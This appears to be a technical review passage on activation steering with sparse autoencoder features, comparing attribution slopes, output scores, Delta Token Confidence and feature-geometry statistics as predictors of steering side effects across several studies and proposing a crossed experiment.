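A slope that is accurate at low steering strength can also be a poor predictor of the loss at higher strengths. On an activation plateau, two features may both have slopes near zero, even though steering with one leaves the plateau at half the strength needed with the other.

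### Features that fire and features that act

Attribution and slope would rank features similarly if the features that fire on some content were also the ones that influence it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) studied a related question on the 2B and 9B Gemma-2 models, using 100 random features from each layer.

They began by passing each feature's decoder direction straight to the model's output step, which gives a list of the 20 tokens that the direction most favours. They then computed two scores:

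- **Input score:** the share of the tokens on which the feature fires most strongly that are also on its list.
- **Output score:** how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the best-placed token on the list, weighted by that token's rank. The prompt is always "In my experience,".

Most features scored high on at most one of the two measures, the input score and the output score. High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones, while features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. A feature's activations are therefore a poor guide to the effect of amplifying it.

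The output score compares pushes of nearly equal size. Each push is ten times the activation of the strongest feature on the prompt, so all pushes at a given layer have the same size if the decoder directions are equally long. Differences in output score within a layer therefore reflect the direction of the push rather than its size.

Dropping features with low output scores improved steering. The steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list without filtering and 1.1 to 1.4 with the strictest filter. Random subsets of the same size did not significantly improve steering. The filter also helped among late-layer features alone, so its benefit does not come only from selecting late layers.

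On AxBench, a test that combines presence of the concept, fluency and compliance with instructions, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, or by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. Arad and colleagues describe a nearly threefold improvement because they compare their filtered results with the lower scores that AxBench's creators had published for SAEs, rather than with their own unfiltered runs.

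These results concern steering's intended effect, and the study didn't test accuracy on unrelated tasks. A low output score doesn't make a feature safe to steer. One layer-8 feature that fires on the word "primary" had an output score of 0.000005, yet strong steering along it reduced the text to repetitions of "school". The output score measures a feature's influence on its own list of tokens, so it may not predict damage to arithmetic, which depends on the feature's influence on the answers.

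### Attribution against correlation

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, selected features by attribution on one task, removed them, and measured the effect on that task and on others. In four tasks, they asked Gemma-2-9B to assign a race or gender to names, which has a correct answer in their data, or to professions, where the answers expose stereotypes. In a fifth, the model assigned education levels to professions.

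For each task, they took the 100 features per layer with the largest absolute attribution, computed with integrated gradients. For comparison, they took the 100 whose activation correlated most strongly with a demographic label. They measured bias as the KL divergence of the model's answers from an even split, or from US labour statistics in the case of education. The table gives three of the results, as percentage changes from the unablated model:

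| Features removed | Accuracy on names | Bias on professions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender of names, by attribution | +0.8% | −6.1% |
| Race of names, by attribution | −2.1% | −34.2% |
| Race of professions, by correlation | −14.5% | little change |

Removing the same features had very different effects on different tasks, as it should if feature importance explains the damage. Removing the education task's attribution features raised education bias by 75.5%, because the model then answered "Bachelor's" for most professions. The same removal lowered gender and race bias by 9–10%. Removing the features chosen by correlation lowered education bias by about 31%.

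The race result casts some doubt on attribution as a measure of importance. Shan and Mueller chose those features for their contribution to the answers about names, yet removing 100 of them per layer reduced accuracy on names by only 2.1%. Other features may have compensated for their removal. Ranking by absolute value also selects both helpful and harmful features, so the effects of removing them can cancel out. And accuracy can stay the same while the loss rises.

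Part of the 34.2% reduction in measured bias could be damage, because a model that assigned races to professions at random would score as unbiased. Shan and Mueller also did not match the lengths of the edits. Features that correlate with a label may fire more strongly, which would make removing them a larger perturbation. The study supports the idea that different tasks depend on different features, but it tested only removal, so it cannot show what amplifying the same features would do.

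### The choice of loss and the average over prompts

A feature's slope on a task is an average over prompts, so it can be small even when the feature has large effects on individual prompts. Hu and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on pairs of original and reworded questions. They replaced the attention output at layer 54 on the reworded question with the output from the original, then made the reverse swap. They scored each pair by how much the first swap raised the margin and the second lowered it. The average score over 357 rewordings was 0.05. The average was 0.38 where the rewording had lowered the margin without causing an error, −0.40 where it had raised the margin, and 1.18 for the 11 rewordings that had caused errors.

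Some cancellation was inevitable, because restoring the original undoes the rewording's effect, good or bad. But a feature's slopes can also cancel across prompts. If steering helps some prompts and hurts others, accuracy could fall even though the average slope is zero.

The order of the answer options can also affect results. When Hu and colleagues rotated the options through four orders, 32 rewordings caused an error in at least one order, and 28 of these did so in only one. O'Brien and colleagues found that steering can make a model favour one letter, so a slope measured with a single order could partly reflect the letter of the correct answer. Slopes on multiple-choice tests should therefore be measured across all the orders.

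Averaging over more prompts reduces noise but not the error from curvature. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that attribution's error for a given component tends to have the same sign on every prompt of a task. They measured some effects exactly, computed each component's average error, and corrected the estimates for new prompts by that amount. This cut the error of the averaged estimates by 75% to 79% on a fact-completion task. A few steered runs per feature might correct its slope in the same way.

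The choice of outcome measure can also change a comparison. Using attribution, Elimadi found that a version of GPT-2 trained to resist small perturbations used fewer features than the standard version with each of three SAEs. When he instead removed features and measured the shift in all next-token probabilities, the order of the two models reversed for one of the three SAEs.

Methods for choosing steering directions often assume that the intended effect grows linearly with the push and the side effects grow quadratically. Wang and colleagues make this assumption when they look for the direction that produces a required change in the concept with the least movement of the output. *CANS* (2026) likewise maximises a linear benefit under a quadratic constraint. If the loss on an unrelated task has a clear slope along the chosen direction, a purely quadratic limit leaves out most of the damage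 from small pushes.

### A crossed test

To separate the explanations, an experiment should cross several features with several tasks, push along every feature by the same lengths, and use several lengths in both directions. Researchers would compute the slope for each feature and task beforehand, then steer and measure the change in each task's loss. They could fit the results with:

change in loss = β·s·gᵢⱼ + s²·(FᵢTⱼ + Iᵢⱼ)

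Here s is the perturbation size, negative for pushes in the opposite direction, and gᵢⱼ is the slope of task j along feature i. Fᵢ is the feature's general harmfulness, Tⱼ is the task's fragility, and Iᵢⱼ is whatever remains for that particular pair. β measures how well the slopes predict the first-order effect and should be close to 1 if they are accurate. The explanations predict:

| If damage depends on | Slopes | Fᵢ | Iᵢⱼ |
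|---|---|---|---|
| Size alone | No effect | Equal for all features | Zero |
| Size and a direction's general harmfulness | No effect, or the same ranking of features on every task | Unequal | Zero |
| Size and importance to each task | β near 1, with rankings that differ between tasks | Equal or unequal | Often not zero |

If importance means the loss from removing a feature rather than the slope, Iᵢⱼ should be larger for feature-task pairs with larger ablation losses, once we correct for the feature's natural activation.

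The model multiplies a feature term by a task term because a direction that is three times as harmful as another on every task is not evidence of an effect specific to one feature-task pair. Adding the terms instead would produce an interaction even in this case, because the gap between the two directions would be wider on the more fragile task. The most convincing interaction is a reversal, where one feature is worse on arithmetic and the other is worse on law, since rescaling the tasks cannot remove it.

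The cross-task check for ablation losses also works for slopes. If the slopes on law predict the damage on arithmetic as well as the slopes on arithmetic do, the slopes measure general harmfulness.

Several push sizes are necessary because the slope matters most when the push is small. According to *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), dividing a response by the size of the intervention leaves the first-order effect plus an error proportional to that size. A plot of damage per unit of push against push size should therefore start as a straight line, whose intercept is the slope and whose steepness is half the curvature. A sudden bend would suggest that the activation has left a plateau, beyond which the formula above would no longer apply.

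The set of features should include silent features with large slopes, like A, and active features with small ones. If the features with large slopes were also the most active, the results would not show which property predicts damage. The set could also include random directions and differences between natural activations, treated as features. The prompts for computing slopes should differ from those for measuring damage, so that a good prediction reflects the task rather than particular questions.

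Such an experiment is feasible. With 40 features, six tasks, five steering sizes in each direction and 200 prompts per task, it needs 480,000 steered runs. Computing the slopes for every feature in the dictionary takes only 1,200 forward and backward passes, but it requires examples of each task, which Duan's predictors do not need.

### The closest existing study

No published study seems to have run this whole design. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered two Gemma-3 models and Qwen2.5-7B towards 47 to 52 behaviours, one at a time and at five strengths. Another model scored every output from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours, such as concision, thoroughness and refusal. For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a line to the scores against steering strength.

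Between a third and a half of the pairs showed a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the scores by about 0.007, so the effects depend on direction.

A single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explains about 64% of the variance in the table of side effects. The pattern's contribution to each entry is one number for the steered behaviour times one number for the measured behaviour. This is the same form as FᵢTⱼ in the crossed test, except that the numbers can be negative. About half of the significant effects stayed largely the same after the researchers removed the pattern, which means that many pairs of behaviours also have an effect that the pattern does not account for.

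Ong and colleagues correctly predicted the sign of 68% to 78% of the major side effects without steering. They estimated how the steering vector would change as it passed through later layers, then applied a linear detector for the measured behaviour to the estimate. The detector's output serves much like a slope. The size of an effect depended mostly on which behaviour was measured, much as expected from Tⱼ.

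Their results also suggest that overlap between steering directions does not fully explain side effects. The cosine between two directions is the same whichever one a researcher steers, but the side effects often differed. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs, and the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variance.

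The study leaves the cause of damage open. The researchers steered each behaviour only at strengths where the text did not degenerate, so the design excluded the worst damage. The range of strengths differed between behaviours, so the pushes were not equal in size. The researchers also measured styles of answer rather than task losses, and steered with differences between average activations rather than SAE features. The same set-up would become the crossed test if it used SAE features, equal pushes and task losses, and did not exclude broken text.

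## Predicting side effects from feature statistics

Computing slopes requires examples of each task. It takes less work to compute a few statistics for each feature once and use them to predict its side effects on any text. Duan tested this in June 2026 on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

### Consistency and spread

In each model, Duan sampled 300 SAE features, leaving out those that almost never or almost always fire. He added each feature's decoder direction with a coefficient of 1 at the last token of 48-token passages from Wikipedia. For each feature, he used some passages where it fires strongly, some where it fires weakly or not at all, and some chosen at random.

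He measured two properties of the result. Consistency, which he calls stability, is high if steering changes the logits in the same way in every passage. He calculated it as the average cosine between each passage's change and the mean change. Unlike the absolute version, the signed version penalises changes that point the opposite way.

Spread, which he calls collateral, is the number of often-active features in a second SAE, one to four layers later, whose activation changes by more than 0.05. In some comparisons he divided this count by the effect size, the average length of the logit change, to get spread per unit effect.

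### The predictors

All the predictors come from the SAE's weights, the model's output matrix or activations on unsteered text. Two of them turned out to matter most:

- **Decoder crowding** is the average absolute cosine between a feature's decoder direction and its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. It is almost the same as Khan and colleagues' neighbour density.
- **Direct-logit footprint** is the vector of logit changes that the decoder direction would cause if it went straight to the output, skipping the later layers. Duan used its length and how concentrated it is on a few tokens.

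The others include the lengths of the feature's encoder and decoder vectors, how often it fires, and how many other features fire alongside it.

Duan fitted a linear regression on four-fifths of the features and predicted the outcomes for the remaining fifth, rotating until he had covered all of them. He scored the predictions by rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. The baseline used only statistics of how strongly the feature fires, which he calls activation magnitude. The "no-magnitude" set used everything else:

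| Model | Signed consistency: baseline | Signed consistency: no-magnitude | Spread: baseline | Spread: no-magnitude | Average gain, eight outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.250 | 0.554 | 0.301 | 0.556 | 0.249 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.292 | 0.590 | 0.019 | 0.613 | 0.299 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.119 | 0.396 | 0.293 | 0.381 | 0.182 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.024 | 0.447 | 0.247 | 0.631 | 0.386 |

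A feature's activation strength is a poor predictor of the effect of a fixed-size perturbation along it. In GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, adding the activation-magnitude statistics to the other predictors changed the average correlation by less than 0.02.

The average gains are harder to interpret than the individual correlations. For absolute consistency on Gemma, the no-magnitude predictors had a correlation of only 0.03, but the gain was 0.21 because the baseline was −0.18. Llama's average also covers a different list of outcomes, including effect size, which isn't a side effect. Without effect size, the average gain falls from 0.386 to about 0.348.

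The best single predictor of spread was crowding in GPT-2 (a correlation of 0.466) and the length of the direct-logit footprint in Pythia (0.391) and Llama (0.464). In Gemma, the strongest relationship was between encoder length and signed consistency (0.350). Duan concludes that the method carries over between models but that no single predictor does. This is some evidence against overlap between features being a general cause of side effects, but the models used different types of SAE, which could explain why the best predictor changed.

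### Equal coefficients and equal sizes

Beating the activation-magnitude baseline doesn't refute the size explanation, because that baseline measures how strongly a feature activates naturally, not how large the perturbation is. With a coefficient of 1, the perturbation size is the length of the feature's decoder direction.

In GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, all the decoder directions have the same length, so every feature received a push of the same size. The features still differed in consistency and spread, and the predictors accounted for part of the difference. This is evidence that direction has an effect, and it covers 900 features, far more than the size-matched steering experiments did.

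In Llama, the standard deviation of decoder length is 26% of the mean, so a feature one standard deviation above the mean received a perturbation 1.7 times as long as a feature one standard deviation below it. Duan classes decoder length as geometry, so the "no-magnitude" predictors for Llama appear to include perturbation size. Decoder length had a correlation of 0.727 with effect size and 0.414 with spread. The direct-logit footprint also grows with decoder length. Llama's gain is the largest of any model's, but it therefore provides the least evidence about direction.

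The pushes were also very small. The average KL divergence between steered and unsteered predictions was about 0.007 in Pythia, 0.001 in Gemma and even less in GPT-2. For comparison, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found no detectable harm on Gemma-2-2B from a single-feature push of length 200. Duan's results describe how models respond to small pushes, and features could rank differently at strengths that ruin an answer.

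### Residualization

The predictors may only identify features with large effects. Duan tested this by residualization, which removes the part of an outcome that other variables can explain. He fitted consistency as a linear function of effect size, intervention value and natural activation. He then subtracted the fitted value from each feature's measured consistency and tried to predict the difference, called the residual.

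The table gives the correlations for the no-magnitude predictors before and after this correction:

| Model | Signed, before | Signed, after | Absolute, before | Absolute, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.554 | 0.556 | 0.552 | 0.555 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.590 | 0.490 | 0.590 | 0.490 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.396 | 0.237 | 0.028 | 0.008 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.447 | 0.366 | 0.358 | 0.290 |

Duan concludes that the signal remained after the correction in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama but not in Gemma. On Gemma, absolute consistency was unpredictable even before the correction. Predictions of signed consistency still carried some information about how features ranked, but the predicted values were less accurate than guessing the average for every feature.

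The correction controls for less than it seems to. The intervention value was 1 for every feature, so it can't explain differences between features. The correction also doesn't directly remove the effect of decoder length in Llama, although effect size is a partial proxy for it.

It may also control for too much. In the three models with equal decoder lengths, differences in effect size mostly reflect how strongly the later layers respond to each direction, since perturbation size can't account for them. That response is close to the slope in the importance explanation. Natural activation is also part of how much a model uses a feature. Controlling for effect size and natural activation could therefore remove some of the effect of importance, so the weaker signal on Gemma is not evidence that perturbation size explains the side effects there.

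Duan residualized only consistency. For spread, which is closer to damage, he divided by effect size instead. This correction is fair only if the number of features that cross the threshold grows in proportion to the effect.

### Choosing features before steering

Duan also tested whether the predictions could help someone choose features. He trained a regression on some of the features and used it to rank the rest from "clean" (high consistency and low spread per unit effect) to "messy". He kept only features with middling predicted effect sizes, then steered the two ends of the ranking on new passages. Each group had 25 to 32 features:

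| Model | Consistency, clean / messy | Spread per unit effect, clean / messy | Effect size, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 | 3.52 / 3.80 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 37.6 / 32.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.433 / 0.450 | 34.2 / 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.209 / 0.281 | 12.82 / 12.85 |

On Llama, the clean features had 26% less spread per unit effect. The two groups had almost the same effect size, so effect size does not explain the difference. On Pythia, the clean features were more consistent but had no clear advantage in spread.

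However, this benefit did not hold consistently. When Duan repeated the Llama experiment with SAEs four times as large, the gap in spread narrowed (0.248 against 0.293) and was no longer statistically significant. On GPT-2, the clean features had less spread per unit effect at coefficients of 0.5 and 1, but not clearly at 2. A coefficient of 2 is still small, so the ranking may not help at normal steering strengths.

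### Spread and lost accuracy

Steering is supposed to change later features, so a change in them isn't necessarily damage. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes a feature of Gemma-2-2B that fires on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years, and the features for those digits became more active in its text. A count of changed features would treat these increases as side effects, though they follow naturally from the steered feature's role. Conversely, steering that changes only one later feature could ruin arithmetic if the answer depends on that feature.

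Duan's predictors also can't distinguish between tasks. Crowding and footprint give each feature one value, so they predict the same harm to arithmetic as to law. In the crossed test, they could help predict Fᵢ, a feature's general harmfulness, but not Iᵢⱼ, the part of the harm specific to a feature and a task. Even if they predicted Fᵢ perfectly, they wouldn't show whether damage depends on what each task uses.

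### Fixing the effect and measuring the strength

Khan and colleagues measured how much steering each feature needs to produce a set increase in refusals, whereas Duan fixed the coefficient and measured what happened. They chose features that fire more often on safety-related prompts than on neutral text and that have some effect on the output. They steered each feature at coefficients from 0.25 to 20 on 100 prompts and recorded the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points.

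The table gives the rank correlation between neighbour density and this coefficient, among the features that reached the target. A negative value means that crowded features needed less steering:

| Model and layer | Features | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 88 | −0.288 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, larger SAE | 89 | −0.435 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 73 | −0.512 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 73 | −0.546 |
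| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 54 | −0.327 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 300 | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 300 | −0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 98 | about 0 |

The relationship is useful only for ranking features. A regression on crowding and two related statistics explained at most 7% of the variance in the logarithm of the required coefficient, so researchers can't use it to choose a coefficient. Crowding ranked features better than a quick trial run at a coefficient of 1. With the larger SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the change in refusals in that trial had a correlation of only −0.339 with the required coefficient.

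Khan and colleagues explain the pattern by what the neighbours represent. In one set of 73 features, the neighbours of the easily steered ones were 3.4 times as closely aligned with an average refusal direction. This evidence is partly circular, because they computed that direction from the same features' decoder vectors. But if the explanation is right, crowding makes a feature easier to steer when its neighbours also promote refusal. Those neighbours might have nothing to do with arithmetic, so a crowded feature could be easy to steer without steering it being unusually harmful to other tasks.

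### Ease of steering and damage

A feature that needs a smaller push for its intended effect isn't always safer, because it may do more damage per unit of push. Here are two invented features whose damage grows with the square of the coefficient s:

| | Crowded feature | Isolated feature |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient needed for the intended effect | 3 | 6 |
| Damage at coefficient s | 0.02s² | 0.01s² |
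| Damage when both are steered at 3 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Damage when both reach the intended effect | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The crowded feature does more damage than the isolated one at equal perturbation size, but less at equal effect. Comparing features at equal effect is useful for choosing one to produce a certain amount of refusal, but testing whether size or importance causes the damage requires comparing them at equal size. If size alone mattered, both features would have the same damage curve, and the isolated one would still do more damage at equal effect because it needs a larger perturbation. Unequal damage at equal effect is therefore not evidence for the importance explanation.

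The two studies suggest that crowding could have opposing effects. In GPT-2, crowded features had more spread at equal perturbation size, while in Gemma-2-2B, they needed less steering. Nobody has measured both effects on the same features, so it is unclear which is larger. In Gemma-2-2B, Duan's crowding measures alone predicted spread only weakly (0.172).

Khan and colleagues propose measuring changes on unrelated benchmarks both at each feature's own required coefficient and at a shared coefficient of 1, which would separate the two comparisons. About 24% of their outputs at layer 20 were degenerate, which is some evidence of damage, but they removed those outputs before computing refusal rates. Counting the degenerate outputs for each feature would be an easy first step.

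### Fixing the damage

A third option is to hold the damage constant. Chalnev and colleagues scaled each steering vector until the model's cross-entropy loss rose by 0.5, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.65. They needed a separate scale for each vector because Gemma is more sensitive to some directions than to others. If size alone determined damage, the scaled vectors would all have the same length. The spread in their lengths would therefore measure the effect of direction.

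One weakness is that a rise in loss includes the intended effect of steering. A model steered to talk about weddings will predict ordinary text less well, even if it still writes coherently and does arithmetic as well as before. Scaling each vector to a fixed rise in loss on an unrelated task would avoid this problem.

Chalnev and colleagues used the scaling to build vectors that raise one chosen feature and disturb the others as little as possible. They steered with 50,000 vectors, recorded how the features in the generated text changed, and trained a linear map to predict those changes from the vector. They then used the map to build the new vectors. They tested each method on nine topics, multiplied ratings of topic and coherence, each from 0 to 1, to get a score, and compared the methods at their best strengths. The new vectors averaged 0.360, compared with 0.129 for SAE decoder directions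 and 0.217 for differences between average activations. So predicting side effects can help in designing better steering vectors, at least for keeping short continuations coherent. Because the strengths differed, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the vectors' directions.

### Delta Token Confidence

Features that activate on a topic may have little influence on the output, which is why Arad and colleagues select features by output score instead. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, propose another measure of influence, Delta Token Confidence, which doesn't need a list of tokens for each feature. They run the model on "From my experience," with and without amplifying the feature, and compute:

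ΔC = log p(top token, unsteered) − log p(top token, steered)

The top token is the most likely one in each run, so it can differ between the two runs. A positive value means steering made the model less confident, and a negative value means it made the model more confident. Features with extreme values in either direction are selected.

They trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored steering on AxBench, where the maximum is 2:

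| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Delta Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper describes this as a 52.52% improvement over output scores. That figure is the average gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. Relative to the results of output-score selection, the improvements are 41%, 37% and 13%. These may also be overestimates, because the researchers tried several subsets of high-scoring features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

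Wang and colleagues compare their criterion with interpretability scores, which measure how well a written description predicts the texts on which a feature fires. Choosing the 10% most interpretable features lowered the steering score by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and 19% on Gemma-2-9B, and raised it by 10% on Qwen. This agrees with Arad and colleagues' results. However, the comparison doesn't directly test choosing the most active features, because a feature can be easy to describe but rarely fire.

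The new criterion may also depend on activation more than it appears to. The paper describes the amplification as multiplying the feature's activation by 10. If that description is accurate, a feature that is inactive on the test prompt stays at zero, and the criterion can't distinguish it from other inactive features. Adding a fixed length of each decoder direction would avoid this and make the perturbations equal in size.

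Delta Token Confidence measures a feature's influence on the output, whether useful or harmful. A feature that lowers the model's confidence in its next word might introduce a new topic or scramble the text. Steering with the selected features kept the AxBench rating for following instructions at about 1.5 to 2 out of 2, close to the rating without selection. But that rating only measures whether the text is on the same topic as the instruction, and AxBench chooses the best steering strength for each feature. The paper argues that coherence depends mainly on the steering strength and that selection finds features that work at lower strengths. Testing this claim would require steering the model with selected and unselected features, using perturbations of equal size, and measuring its accuracy on unrelated tasks.
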